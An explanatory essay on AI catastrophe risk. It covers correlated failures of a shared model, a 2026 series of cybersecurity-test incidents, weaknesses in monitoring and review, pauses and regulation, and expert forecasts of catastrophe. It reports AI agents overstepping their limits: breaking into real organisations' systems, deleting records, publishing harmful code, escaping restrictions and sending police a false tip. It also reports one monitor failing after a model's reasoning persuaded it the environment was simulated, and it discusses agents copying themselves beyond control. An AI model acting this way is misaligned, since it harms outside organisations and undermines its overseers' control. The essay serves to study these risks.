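On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Market regulators traced the crash to a fund manager's computer program, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its sales to the amount of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price.

High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund manager's program worked as its designers intended, but they had not foreseen how other programs would respond.

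An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the contracts began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, a few to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In 2015 American prosecutors also blamed a British trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

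An automatic brake that worked faster than any person could and the power to cancel trades afterwards limited the harm. An AI developer has a similar brake, because it can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. But that would also stop the work of every customer who relies on the model, and some harm, such as a chemical spill, can't be undone afterwards.

### One fault in a thousand firms

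Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different AI system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. About ten systems would fail in a typical year. A year with more than 20 failures would occur less than once every 500 years, and the chance that all 1,000 would fail in the same year is practically zero.

Now suppose they all use one model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops every copy. The average is still ten failures a year, but 99 years out of 100 have none and the other has 1,000. The chance of at least one year with 1,000 failures in the next 30 years is about 26%.

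A thousand failures at once can do far more harm than the same number spread over a century. If ten hospitals lose their computers, they can send patients elsewhere and borrow technicians, but not if every other hospital has lost its computers too. The last column of the table illustrates this by assuming that harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail together, so ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much harm as one.

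| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that all fail in the same year | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate systems | 10 | practically zero | 110 |
| Ten models, each used by 100 firms | 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1,090 |
| One shared model | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

The developer of a shared model can afford better testing, and one repair helps every customer. But on these assumptions, the shared model would have to be about 90 times less likely to fail before it was as safe as 1,000 separate systems. That figure probably overstates the danger, because firms give the same model different instructions and data, so a fault may appear at only some firms.

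A single faulty update to ordinary software can cause disruption around the world. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

Buying from several suppliers may not help if they all rent the same underlying model. Göpfert and colleagues warn of this dependence in engineering. They say human design teams have biases too, but AI systems' biases are potentially more dangerous because they are "global and systematic". If a widely used model underestimated how quickly a certain kind of bolt wears out, companies that had never dealt with one another could all build the same weakness into their bridges.

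### When the test was not a test

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases the search found in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

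The same outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each one, Claude had to find a piece of data hidden in the computers of a fictional organisation, and was told that it had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude had to leave alone.

| Model | What happened | Harm |
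|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. | It took login details and user data, and deleted some records. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful code on a public software site, which it said was simulated. | Fifteen real systems ran the code in about an hour. Claude then entered a security company's database. |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |
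| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It tried to abandon the task but couldn't. | It broke into the systems of outside organisations. |

The oldest of the first three incidents found happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The fourth happened in January and took about seven months to find, because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of test, and found no further case as serious.

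Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. In September, it concluded instead that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the targets were real, but the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

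These were therefore accidents that a design fault made worse. Either correct wiring or a model that stopped to check would have prevented them.

Other developers have had similar incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites news reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies, that a Meta system hacked another company, and that an OpenAI agent "infiltrated" an Australian government website. Agents running Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions during security evaluations, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

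Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by late September, companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total is a poor guide to how serious the incidents were. In Anthropic's large search, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million records for closer review, and only the four known incidents turned out to be serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had exploited a software flaw, got around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".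 One false tip wastes a few hours of police time, but thousands could lead a police force to stop reading tips.

### Why the damage stayed small

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours on a narrow task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence. The victims were organisations whose computers could fail without killing anyone. The agents ran on machines that their developer could switch off. A catastrophe would require at least some of these conditions to change.

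In *critical infrastructure*, a similar mistake could cause a disaster. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an electricity company in Ohio, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. Power lines sagged into trees and shut down one after another, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Most had it back within two days. A global disaster would need many separate grids to fail together and stay down, which is more plausible if they all depend on the same AI model.

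*Weapons* leave even less time to catch a mistake. In November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because simulated data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked radars and satellites, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. Claude made the opposite mistake in 2026, when it took real computers for simulated ones. Either mistake could start a war if a machine could fire before people had checked.

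One way of *losing the off switch* would be for agents to copy themselves to computers that their developer doesn't control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. That much damage would pass the MIT AI Risk Initiative's financial threshold for a catastrophe, but Amodei's warning is a forecast, and no agents have yet shown that they could do this.

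People might also be able to switch a system off but be afraid to. If a grid operator had used AI to replace the engineers who knew how to balance supply and demand, shutting down a faulty system could cause the blackout the operator was trying to prevent. The operator could get into this position through years of reasonable decisions to save money, even if the AI never tried to escape or rebel.

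In a crisis, it may be unclear whether AI is to blame. In November 2026, outages hit the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK.

### Too much to check

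People review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading AI companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its coding agents' work went to someone for review. Anthropic's share is lower.

Checking only a small share by hand isn't necessarily dangerous. Banks manually check very few card payments, because software picks out the suspicious ones. But that works only if the software finds the right cases. Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the records of its own incidents and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Two monitors that each miss 10% of problems would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if they missed the same problems.

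The response to an accident can be slow even when detection is quick. On 20 September, an OpenAI monitor took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But the training run continued for another two and a half hours. A large accident would also produce many warnings at once. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 warnings would take nearly two years to review, though the company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

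People may also approve work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts. It quotes an Anthropic employee: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". It also cites a randomised experiment in which programmers who used AI to learn a new tool understood the tool less well than those who didn't use AI.

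Competition discourages companies from slowing down to test their models. Suppose two companies would split a $10 billion market equally, but the first to release a new model would get 60%. Skipping two months of tests to release first would be worth $1 billion to either company. If skipping them raised the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 3%, the expected harm would rise by $2 billion, so the world would be better off if both companies waited. But if a company could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost would rise by just $100 million, much less than the $1 billion it would gain.

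The companies also expect an early lead to grow as models help build their successors. Some of their employees don't welcome the race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Pauses and automatic brakes

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the July disclosures and temporarily stopped some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its own training for two weeks in August. The agent that contacted the chatbot escaped its restrictions on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

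These pauses show that developers can stop when they think they must. A pause prevents accidents while it lasts and gives engineers time to make repairs, but the September escape shows that the repairs may not work. A company that pauses alone also risks losing customers to rivals, so it faces pressure to restart early.

Automatic safeguards can work continuously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. False alarms are still a problem. If a monitor stopped one in 100 harmless actions, it would interrupt nearly every task of 500 actions, and users would soon want to turn it off.

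### Outside evaluators and safety cases

Outsiders can notice problems that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins, with wide access to records and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that lets METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

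This access still depends largely on the companies' consent. METR lists 22 risk assessments on its website and carried out 19 of them with the model's developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. Outside evaluators can also cause accidents, as the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic show. Anthropic now requires its partners to meet security standards before they test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

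A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would put the burden of proof on the developer. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers have outlined a safety case for powerful AI that might be misaligned, but nobody has shown that a real system meets it.

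A safety case is reliable only if its premises are true. A safety case for Anthropic's tests would probably have stated that the machines had no internet access, and it would have prevented the break-ins only if someone had checked that this was true. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers because those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

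### Reporting and audit laws

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, with some protection from punishment, so that other crews can learn from near misses. AI companies have begun to benefit from each other's disclosures in a similar way. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

Until October 2026, much of this reporting was voluntary. Ghaffary reports that on 9 October the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. California's 2025 law on advanced AI already required developers to report critical incidents, but it counted loss of control only if it caused death or injury. None of Anthropic's break-ins would have met that test, although near misses are the cases other developers could learn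 from with the least harm.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 of the cases public. No court has tested the claims, and the cases were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all large developers face the same risks.

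The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost each of the two defendants $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models would matter much more. But lawsuits may make companies more reluctant to look for incidents or record them, which is why NASA's programme protects pilots who report incidents.

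In September, California passed a law on independent organisations that verify AI safety, and on 18 November its governor announced further steps towards mandatory standards. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials issue emergency orders. Such an order could stop an accident only if officials learned of the accident in time and the company could still shut the system down.

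Existing audits often check whether a company has the right procedures rather than whether its staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under an international standard that checks procedures in this way. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could, and repeated failures would block the team's releases.

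Nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent accidents. They would be much better at detecting widespread ignorance than at finding a single dangerous mistake. If staff didn't understand 10% of their projects, 30 randomly chosen audits would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such project. If one project in 10,000 had connected a test to the internet, 30 audits would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

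## How likely are these catastrophes, and why do estimates differ?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so nobody can calculate the chance of one the way insurers calculate the chance of a house fire. In most surveys, the median expert or skilled forecaster puts the chance of a worldwide disaster between 2% and 12%. Individual estimates range from far below 1% to more than 75%. Estimates differ partly because people answer different questions, and partly because people disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone would stop a dangerous system in time.

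### When human-level AI might arrive

An early arrival date leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. Portfolio reports the latest dates from AI Impacts, which ran its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-term questions) in spring 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast.

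| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
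| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test and several exams, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |

The median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40%. The experts' other answers imply that the chance reaches 50% around 2057.

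The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, mainly forecasts an earlier step, when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. AI 2027 put this step in March 2027. The group's forecasters have since moved their own dates both earlier and later.

Forecasters have recently underestimated progress in software. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected eight hours by 2030, but if task length doubled only every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025, it would reach eight hours early in 2027. This is also a reason to expect their AGI dates to be too late, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI than about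 software, because most occupations involve more than well-defined software tasks.

### Different disasters, different numbers

The same panel can give estimates of 5% and 62% when asked about different events. The panel's figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and from Insider.gr. The MIT figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk.

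| Who | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no deadline | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI kills more than 10% of all people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 2.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
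| MIT, experts | One kind of AI risk causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The MIT figures can't simply be combined, because the categories overlap and one cyberattack could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% only if the risks were independent.

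### What the researchers' 10% means

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Their mean estimate on the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%, above the median of 10% because a minority gave very high numbers. About a quarter of respondents to the three versions of this question put the chance at 25% or more.

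A low response rate would bias the result if worried researchers were more likely to reply, but the invitation doesn't mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else. However, the latest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

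The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion may have changed much less. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across the three versions. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10% when close to half of the answers are 10% or higher.

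Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. The form of a question does seem to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiments with members of the public, the median estimate of the probability of extinction dropped from a few per cent to less than one in a million when people first saw the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes. AI researchers probably know more about the subject, but few have practice with tiny probabilities.

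AI Impacts itself advises treating the answers as rough estimates. They are evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 10% rather than 2%.

### Which routes worry people

The most likely AI disasters may have different causes from the deadliest ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Insider.gr reports that forecasters named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and AI that turns against people as causes of an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

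Researchers worry more about misuse than about AI with the wrong goals. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information over the next 30 years. Around 70% felt the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents could be very concerned about a problem without expecting it to kill anyone.

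Seizures of power also rank highly. Of the MIT experts, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns and 23.5% included the centralisation of power, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). If AI advances rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

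### Experts against forecasters

The best-known attempt to settle such disagreements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters made estimates, exchanged arguments for months and then revised their numbers. AI experts' median estimates for this century were 12% for an AI-caused catastrophe and 3% for AI-caused extinction, while superforecasters' were 2.1% and 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* As in the later panel, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

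The gap had narrowed by 2026, when the institute's expert panel gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters 2.4%. The superforecasters' median for the years to 2030 had risen from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though much less time was left. The earlier and later forecasts didn't come from all the same people, so these changes don't show how far any individual changed their mind.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. However, the institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress are not a strong reason to trust them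 on catastrophe.

The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how both sides looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

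The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 32% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

People who work on AI safety often give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety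 staff are overrepresented. Safety staff have seen more of the technology than most forecasters, but many chose their jobs because they were already worried. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton also considers 10% within a decade reasonable but admits that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

### Carlsmith's six steps

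Another way to estimate the risk is to split the argument into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and then multiplied the probabilities together.

| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skill, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
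| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to these numbers change the result considerably. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Among reviewers who applied the same steps, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at more than 77%.

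The AI agents of 2026 make the first two steps look much more likely. But even if both were certain, Carlsmith's estimates for the other four would put the risk at only about 10%. Someone who starts with his numbers and ends up at 50% must also be more pessimistic than he was about how hard it is to build safe systems or whether people will stop unsafe ones.

Soares and others object that splitting a claim into steps lowers the estimated probability. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each gave him about 2% overall, yet he won. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the next three should go up. Similarly, if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, our efforts to prevent it would probably be weaker than we now hope. A list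 of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe, and Carlsmith's leaves out misuse.

Vivid stories can raise estimates instead. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. That can't be right, because a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion.

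AI researchers may have made the same mistake. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 5% for AI in general but 10% for the narrower case in which people fail to control it. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the difference. Nobody has shown which of the two biases is stronger in estimates like Carlsmith's.

### The sceptical case

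*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most complete case for expecting less dramatic change. They think AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories had electric motors for decades before most owners redesigned their production lines to take full advantage of them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and power companies want proof of reliability. People would probably notice an AI's tendency to break rules in minor jobs before they trusted it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can contain faulty systems with limited permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs, even if the systems'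 goals are imperfect.

The employment figures up to mid-2026 fit this account better than the attack on Hugging Face does. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. AI companies were also quick to adopt agents themselves, handing them much of their own programming within about a year. Still, the incident that exposed the fault did limited damage, and OpenAI later held back a model that broke similar limits, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

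The AI pioneer Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human level. He argues that they learn mostly from text and so lack the understanding of the physical world that a small child gains by looking and touching. He has also argued that errors build up because the models produce an answer one piece at a time. With a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, a model would complete 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

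METR's results have badly weakened the argument about errors, at least for software. Time horizons could not have grown from minutes to at least 16 hours if agents could not notice and fix their mistakes. LeCun's point about the physical world holds up better, since most of the year's impressive results involved code and mathematics. Many researchers share his doubts. In the small Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, Playtech.ro reports. Even if LeCun is right about human-level AI, narrower systems could still be dangerous.

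Thorstad questions whether AI could improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. He argues that this would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that supporters of the idea have offered too little evidence for such a strong claim. He cites diminishing returns to research, and also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in what computers can do in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

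On the Epoch Capabilities Index, too, even a large gain in algorithmic efficiency adds only a few points. However, a point has no fixed practical value. The length of task that AI could complete kept doubling while scores rose steadily. METR's study of Anthropic is evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but not of the sustained acceleration that Thorstad wants supporters to demonstrate. His argument also has little bearing on misuse or accidents.

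### Where the disagreement lies

Two people can reach very different estimates without either holding an extreme view at any step. Suppose that a catastrophe requires rapid progress, a dangerous fault that testing misses, and a failure to stop the system in time. Someone who gives these steps 80%, 50% and 50% gets an overall chance of 20%. Someone who gives them 20%, 10% and 6% gets 0.12%. The steps and their probabilities are made up, but the overall chances match the estimates of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

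Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The panel's view of which is likelier is unclear. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misdescribed the question, which asked what share of the panel would eventually say that rapid progress best matched events. An expert could expect a quarter of the panel to say so and still think AI very unlikely to meet the full description.

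Forecasters also disagree about how people would respond to a warning. Some on the panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. People who share this view can cite the training pauses of 2026, while those who doubt it can cite that year's repeated escapes.

Experts disagree partly about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. In a world of rapid progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster. If a government started a nuclear war on the advice of a faulty AI system, these experts would probably count it as an AI catastrophe, while others might blame the weapons or the government.

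Most experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.
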